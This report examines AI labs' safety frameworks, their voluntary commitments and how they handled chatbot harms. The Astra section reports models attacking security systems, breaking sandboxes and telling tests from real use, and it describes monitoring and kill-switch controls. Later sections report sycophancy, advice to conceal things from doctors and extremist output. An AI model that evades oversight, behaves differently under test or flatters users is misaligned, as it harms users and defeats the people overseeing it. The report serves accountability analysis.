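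The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. An appendix on competitors now contains what remains of it. The firm duties to delay concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. In its July wording, the appendix covers three situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
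- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for its safety. It will then match their standard, and delay if it has to.
- One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These conditions are narrow. Leading US labs are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, so clear evidence of a safe lead will be rare. Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors also ends if even one competitor is careless. The most likely situation is a close race with at least one careless lab, and the appendix requires no delay in that case. Since April 2026, the policy has made clear that Anthropic may pause in other situations too, and it now says the company "would strongly consider"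 doing so, but the choice remains Anthropic's.

#### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic mainly argues that if one lab pauses while others continue, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful lab loses its ability to do safety research. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

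Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. If a positive test result would severely harm the company, staff have a reason to want a negative one. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky said the old policy created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he didn't believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, adds that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. Anthropic had said in the old text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

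Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had already predicted in July 2024 that labs would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers behind huge training runs would not tolerate rules that reduced their returns. Gallagher, who cites them, concludes that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. She wants independent bodies to write the standards and check compliance.

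Anthropic doesn't really dispute this diagnosis. It states in its policy that third parties would ideally decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate. The disagreement is about what a lab is obliged to do in the meantime. Anthropic fears a situation in which one lab pausing alone would make the world less safe, but it concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". Since the earlier version already allowed for that situation, Anthropic gave up its promise before it needed to.

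GovAI still thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. It also worries that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Both points are sound, but honesty doesn't give outsiders a fixed standard to hold Anthropic to, as the old promise did.

In its place, Anthropic took on a duty to publish a risk report every three to six months, stating whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a new internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones from misalignment (pursuing aims its developer did not intend) or from automated research. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve the risk report. The board and Anthropic's trust must approve it too if the case for going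 ahead relies heavily on the risk that other labs create anyway.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that it says are not hard commitments. One was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. A lab can therefore act on a goal it isn't bound to meet, although Anthropic both set this target and judged the result.

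### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's rules had their hardest test in August 2026. Under those rules, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

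OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

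OpenAI continued some work on the model. By 18 August, some training and testing met the new requirements, but a significant number of other jobs remained on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. When the monitoring system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

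Some of the delay came instead from OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in. The company had already paused certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the break-in. It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, until 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical, the first model to receive that label. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer underneath. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control. OpenAI deserves credit for applying the stricter label when it could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems.

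In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the framework's condition for release. It planned a broad release of a version with tight limits on cyber work. The advanced abilities would go first to a small group of testers and then to users of Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

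Astra's refusal rate alone could not show that its safeguards were sufficient for release. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would still face other safeguards, such as automatic filters and account monitoring.

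OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems when given very hard or impossible tasks. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. Astra could often tell a test from real use, so its result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use.

The framework led OpenAI to start costly work on safeguards before anyone had proved that Astra was dangerous, and to restrict the model's most dangerous uses. But the duty to delay ended when OpenAI judged its own safeguards sufficient, which it did despite the safety testers' doubts that Rodriguez reported.

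The case also exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. The company had concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. In August it acknowledged that it had not monitored all training and other work in which models used tools.

### Changes after the summer

OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" its current framework and promised to develop the framework further. Constantin (2026) reported this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A series of separate announcements followed.

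In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a lab should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documents would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

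By November, OpenAI had made part of it mandatory internally. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job using AI agents must have an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room checks whether each job may continue, and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. Software that blocks unauthorised work is harder for a hurried researcher to ignore than a policy document, though OpenAI still decides which safety cases to approve.

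OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and then to release. It is less strict about oversight, saying only that the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions. These posts describe stricter practice than the 2025 framework, but none is a new version of it.

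Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect days before the Hugging Face break-in. In October, the company added to its roadmap a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It also raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, which led to the six-week delay. Amodei calls these steps voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. For now, Anthropic's practice is stricter in this respect than its written policy requires.

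### How binding are the rules?

Vague thresholds give labs a lot of discretion. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is one of the more precise, but it is still hard to apply. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If better methods and more computing power normally multiply effective compute by 9 each year, doubling the speed means fitting two years' progress into one, so the yearly factor would have to reach 9 × 9, or 81.

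In July, Anthropic clarified that automation does not cross the threshold on this ground if it only offsets a slowdown in other sources of progress. Suppose the yearly factor would have fallen to 3 without AI researchers, but their work keeps it at 9. Automation has then doubled the speed of progress, since two years at a factor of 3 would also give 9, but overall progress has not accelerated. Anthropic argues that a steady trend may simply continue, whereas the rule is meant to catch runaway self-improvement. That is defensible, but a lab could become heavily dependent on AI researchers without triggering this part of the rule. The firmest duties to delay depend on the same threshold, which Anthropic admits has "proven difficult to operationalize".

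OpenAI's wording has already caused a dispute. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that label should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had to apply those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the wording was clear. No independent body existed to settle the matter before release.

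Precise numbers don't solve the problem if the lab decides when they apply. Gallagher reports that a week after xAI published its 50% limit on lying, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit did not cover a model built for coding. Google made a similar judgment in February 2026, when it updated its Deep Think mode. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that the older model's evaluations applied, then said that it had run additional ones, leaving outsiders to rely on its own account of the result.

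It is also unclear how much protection is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, found the general direction of the safeguards against misuse sound but the required level of assurance unclear. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on such questions, but the company's leadership can reject its advice.

Finally, a lab can amend its rules. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the trust, and the company must publish and record each change, but not before the day it takes effect. The company could therefore relax a threshold on the same day it releases a model that would have crossed the old one. A waiting period of a few months, except for changes that make the rules stricter, would prevent this with little downside.

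The law does little to hold the companies to their detailed promises, because both keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this, while its Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law requires. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's equivalent is much less detailed than its voluntary policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. A lab that breaks its stricter voluntary rules therefore risks mainly its reputation, and it can avoid even that risk by changing the rules first.

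## Have the labs kept their public promises?

A lab can rewrite its own safety framework more easily than it can take back a promise to a government. The leading labs made two large sets of such promises, one to the White House in 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in 2024. No law enforces either set, so academics, watchdogs and journalists have tried to check from outside whether the labs kept them.

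### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. All 16 made essentially the same eight promises. They agreed to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their models' weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to label AI-made sound and images, publish reports on their models, study harms to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

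*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The researchers looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored each company. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

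The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. (Versions of the paper differ slightly, and some put the average at 53% or 54%.)

The companies did worst on protecting their weights, which matters because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, including the software company Palantir. In a table in the same paper, Palantir instead gets full marks by default because it isn't known to develop frontier models, and that alone raises the average to 23%. The result is poor either way, and no company that was assessed on weight security scored more than 67%.

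#### Did the early signatories do better?

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. The first group's extra time explains little of the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the promises better.

The scores support this. Inflection, a smaller company, signed in July but scored only 37%. The other six early signatories, which are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%. The ten companies outside the forum averaged 41%. Forum membership itself earned a company two of the 30 points, but that accounts for less than 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. Large frontier developers have safety teams and publish long reports on their models, so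 they had much more to show.

#### How one point is won or lost

One indicator is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who might steal model weights. The companies had promised a "robust" programme, as good as the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. To earn the point, a company had to show publicly that it had such a programme for its models or AI services.

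Anthropic got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had an insider risk programme. Meta got zero because it said it intended to have one but gave no evidence that it had set one up. OpenAI got zero because the researchers found no evidence of one. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to other companies, but it got zero because it did not clearly state that it used this detection for its own AI.

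A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a one means that they found some. Neither score shows whether the programme would catch a thief. A company may also have good reason to say little about its security, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

Anthropic makes no audio or image models, so it got all four points for labelling such content by default. Without those four indicators, it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77% instead of 80%. Such default points raised the average for labelling to 92%. Among the eight companies that do make these models, the average was 84%, still higher than for any other commitment.

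The scores may also be too harsh. The July signatories' promises covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, but the researchers scored each company on its flagship model. For Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model that may have fallen outside the promise. On a literal reading, Microsoft could fairly object to losing points on it, though few people who heard the announcement in 2023 would have expected the promises to cover so few models.

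### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. The central promise was that companies that had not yet published a safety framework would do so before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. That summit opened on 10 February 2025.

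According to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company also promised that its framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. The company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that tracks AI companies, checked all 16 companies on the day of the deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Even the better frameworks had vague risk thresholds that left out some dangers.

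The labs do better when judged on whether they published a framework than on its quality. METR (2025) counted 12 published frameworks by March 2025. Ten came from the original 16 signatories, although xAI's was still a draft, and two came from Magic and Nvidia, which had signed later. Of the other six original signatories, IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese developer Zhipu had published nothing that METR counted.

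When METR counted again in December 2025, four more companies had joined the original 16, but only the same 12 had published frameworks. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, reported that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Both were by then more than a year late. The deadline got most of the leading labs to publish, but the others faced no consequence strong enough to make them do the same.

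It is harder to say whether the companies that did publish have kept the rest of the promise. Four of them have since weakened their pledges to pause, which were their way of carrying out the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot contain. But *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) lets a company change its approach as long as it explains the change publicly. Anthropic explained its change at length, so it has a good case that it kept to the letter of the commitments, even though governments got less than they thought they had been promised.

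### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on a wider range of conduct. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents, press reports, and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, with each expert covering the areas they knew best. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

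| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | D- | F |
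| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | D- | F |

The top three companies all did best on sharing information and worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reported a persistent gap between the frameworks companies publish and what they do. Its reviewers found that companies still lacked basics such as independent oversight and clearly defined triggers for safeguards.

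#### How far can the grades be trusted?

The grades are less precise than they look. A C+ begins at 2.3 on the index's scale, and OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score was 0.02 points below that cutoff. Reviewers could weigh the indicators within each area as they liked. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the seven agreed or one severe reviewer lowered the grade.

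As Axios points out, the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute promoted, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company can reasonably reject the ban and still be careful, so this second indicator measures agreement with the institute more than safety.

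The effect on the results is probably small. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, one of them would make up a sixtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.07 points. That could raise OpenAI's C to a C+ but could not move Mistral or xAI into the top half.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, which customers can download, adapt and fit with their own safety controls. This objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by retraining a model. But a company with open models can still publish a safety framework, which Mistral promised to do in Seoul.

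Wang and colleagues, academics who used a different method, found nearly the same ranking, which is the best evidence that the institute's views did not produce it. Among the four companies that lead the index, they put OpenAI slightly ahead of Anthropic, followed by Google and then Meta. The Midas Project, like the institute, put Anthropic first. But all three assessments relied mainly on what the companies publish, so a lab that writes well about safety but practises it badly could have misled all of them.

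The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It does not assess how well labs protect their model weights because the labs disclose so little. Its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, some weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The index seems to have some influence. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies showed little or no interest in the survey at first but that it now affects their internal discussions. He is not a neutral judge, but more than half of the companies answered the survey.

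### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Broad scores may not show whether a lab kept a particular expensive promise. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on superalignment, meaning ways to control AI much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

In May 2024, Fortune cited people familiar with the team who said it had never received that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

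OpenAI's promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the chips the company had "to date" in July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 chips then and its supply doubled every year, the promised 20 chips would be only 2.5% of its supply three years later. Even that would have been a lot of money for safety research. But OpenAI never explained publicly how it would count the 20%, so outsiders could not check whether it kept the promise, and the public learned of the shortfall only because people who knew the team talked to a reporter.

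The testimony suggests that OpenAI broke its promise, and OpenAI has not published how much computing power the safety work received, which could refute the testimony. OpenAI could argue that it moved the work to other teams, and a company may have good reasons to reorganise its research, but it could have made that argument and still published the figures.

### Late system cards

The White House signatories promised to report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests. Labs usually do this in a system card, which Google calls a model card. The card is most useful on the day of release, because people immediately start relying on the model or trying to misuse it.

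Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Google argued that the release was experimental and that the documentation would follow when the model became generally available. It published the card 22 days later, on 16 April, and critics said it contained little about safety testing. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

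Both sides can find support in the wording. The passages on public reporting that Wang and colleagues scored set no date, and Google published its card before it declared the model generally available in June. But the public was already using the model in March, and calling it experimental did nothing to protect them. If a lab can delay its safety report by labeling the release differently, the promise does little to constrain it in the weeks when the report matters most.

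OpenAI also relied on a label when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. This reason is more defensible, since a weaker model should add less danger than those already tested, but the company again decided for itself whether its promise applied.

### Which promises do labs keep?

The labs have been best at keeping promises that are easy to keep and also help their business. In the White House study, all 16 companies reported what their models can do, which is also good advertising. All 16 had joined a forum on safety standards, and all but Apple had published a list of forbidden uses, which also protects them if a customer misbehaves.

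The labs have done worse on promises that are harder or more awkward to keep. Of the 16 companies, only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they regularly shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Four developers agreed in November 2023 to give the equivalent British institute access, but three had reportedly not done so by late April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Difficulty doesn't explain every failure, though. None of the 16 earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which would have been fairly easy, but few people were checking and no customer was asking for it.

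Vague wording lets a company keep a promise without achieving much. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review after one year, found that most companies were technically meeting most of their commitments, but often weakly. The companies had promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, but Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their rewards, though these are among the flaws that matter most for misuse. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the labs, told Transformer that a scheme with such gaps arguably still complies.

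#### Bad conduct or poor disclosure?

A company can score low because it did not act or because it did not disclose what it did. Suppose that 60 of 100 companies have a programme against insider threats, but only 24 of them describe it in public. A study of public evidence would give the industry 24%, and 36 of the 76 companies that scored zero would have kept the promise. For promises about security, a low average is therefore weak evidence of bad conduct.

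A company's silence is much stronger evidence of a broken promise when the promise was to publish. If a company promised to publish a safety framework or a report on its tests and did not, it broke that promise, whatever it did in private. This applies to the missing Seoul frameworks, and to the 11 companies without adequate safety evaluations, except where their models fell outside the commitments. These are the strongest findings against the companies, and most concern firms other than the leading labs.

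High scores can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming based on its published reports. Yet Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed the internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into a single week. An employee told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. The leading labs earn points for disclosing the most, but their employees' accounts to reporters suggest that the labs sometimes behave worse than their documents indicate.

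Better-designed promises would make it easier to judge whether labs keep them. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state exactly what would count as keeping them, fit each company's business, and require a public report, for example after six months. Anthropic already keeps a web page listing its commitments and what it has done about each, and any other lab could easily do the same. But such a page contains only the lab's own account, so someone with access to the lab's records also needs to check promises about security or computing power.

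## How have the labs reacted when their chatbots harmed users?

Outsiders know more about faulty chatbots than about the security of model weights or computing budgets, because any user can publish a bad reply within minutes. OpenAI, xAI and Meta all dealt with such faults in 2025 and 2026. The dates show how long each company took to respond, and whether it acted before or after journalists, courts and regulators stepped in.

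### OpenAI's flattering update

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to please its user at the expense of truth or the user's welfare. According to OpenAI's own review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's staff had discussed this risk in GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, well before it caused a scandal. But none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured it.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this helped weaken an existing reward that had limited flattery, because people often like agreeable answers. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

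OpenAI had some warning, because some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But its formal tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched it because of the users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers.

The company then acted quickly. On Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The public knows of the testers' doubts because OpenAI disclosed them in its review on 2 May. The company promised to test for sycophancy, give testers' views more weight and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

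Users had complained, but no court or regulator had forced OpenAI to act. The company still had the old version, so going back to it was easy.

### The deaths and the lawsuits

The version OpenAI restored was still GPT-4o, and families later blamed that model for several deaths. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to Edelson PC (2026), his parents' law firm. He died two weeks before the flattering update, so if GPT-4o contributed to his death, the fault predated the update and the rollback did not remove it.

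Adam's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. They allege that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content (Fortune, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). If these figures are right, OpenAI's software detected the danger, but the company had no adequate response in place.

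OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company told the court that Adam had broken its terms of service, had reported suicidal thoughts since the age of 11, and had said that a higher dose of his medication made his depression worse. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

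A death that follows long conversations with a chatbot doesn't prove that the conversations caused it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The world's suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, and at that rate about 45,000 of those users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. But if ChatGPT raised the rate by just 1%, it would cause about 450 extra deaths a year, and nobody could tell from the total which ones they were.

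The point about the terms of service is much weaker as a defence of OpenAI's conduct, whatever its value in court, because safeguards against self-harm are meant for users like a teenager in crisis. Whether OpenAI responded appropriately depends on what it knew and did at the time. A court can examine that even if it never settles what caused the death.

### What OpenAI repaired, and when

In early August 2025, before the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it added reminders to take breaks. This followed bad publicity in June, when a New York Times article described users' delusional spirals. The article also prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy.

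On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), explaining that it had meant to wait until after its next major update but that recent cases had persuaded it to speak sooner. It acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). This weakness is serious because people who depend on a chatbot tend to have long conversations with it.

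A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month and said the work was already under way. That may be true, but the lawsuit probably brought at least the announcement forward.

On 3 October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, by then a version of GPT-5. OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it consulted more than 170 mental health experts and cut inadequate replies by 65–80%. In OpenAI's tests, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91% for conversations about suicide and from 50% to 97% for those showing emotional dependency, The Decoder reports. For signs of psychosis or mania, it rose from 27% to 92%, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed such signs, which would be 350,000 people out of 500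 million.

These are OpenAI's own figures, and it used AI models to grade the replies in its baseline safety tests, though outside experts also reviewed more than 1,800 replies. The starting scores are more revealing because they belong to the model that was the default on 15 August, more than three months after OpenAI promised to let bad behaviour block a launch. OpenAI built some of these tests only later, so it may not have known how poor the scores were, which would mean it had promised to block launches over faults it couldn't yet measure.

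GPT-4o stayed available for much longer. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested, and within days the company brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew the model from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. That was 171 days after the Raines sued and one day after the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy. Wan's parents allege that GPT-4o planned how she would come off her medication and urged her not to tell her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that it had since discontinued the model.

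Later fixes dealt more directly with long conversations. OpenAI gave its models short summaries of earlier warning signs and reported that safe replies improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. It also sends parents safety notifications about their teenagers, but only through its parental controls.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, after the new protections had arrived. His parents allege that 23 days before his death he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They say he had no history of mental illness. Parents who see nothing wrong have little reason to set up an alert, so a protection they must switch on may miss such a child.

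#### Where the litigation stands

In February 2026, a judge coordinated 12 cases in San Francisco, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. By August, the court had got as far as approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

Other cases are proceeding separately. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut, reasoning that OpenAI might have known different things about the risk to others than about the risk of self-harm (Daily Journal). Eight state attorneys general sued on 14 October. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In late November, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss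 suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that on 1 December 2026 the families in San Francisco were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. Their claims about the deaths therefore remain allegations, but OpenAI has admitted to the sycophantic update and the weakness in long conversations.

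### Grok's posts and pictures

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to people in public on the social network X, so its faults are unusually easy to see. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, and promised to publish its prompts and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks. Days earlier, xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI began deleting the posts the same day, removed the instruction and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. The next day, a Turkish court ordered some of Grok's content blocked, and Poland's digital minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission.

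xAI apologised on 12 July. It said that faulty instructions had been active for 16 hours, including one to reply like a human and "keep it engaging", and that these had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users. It removed them and published the new prompt. The cleanup was quick, but the monitoring that xAI had promised in May had not prevented a worse failure two months later.

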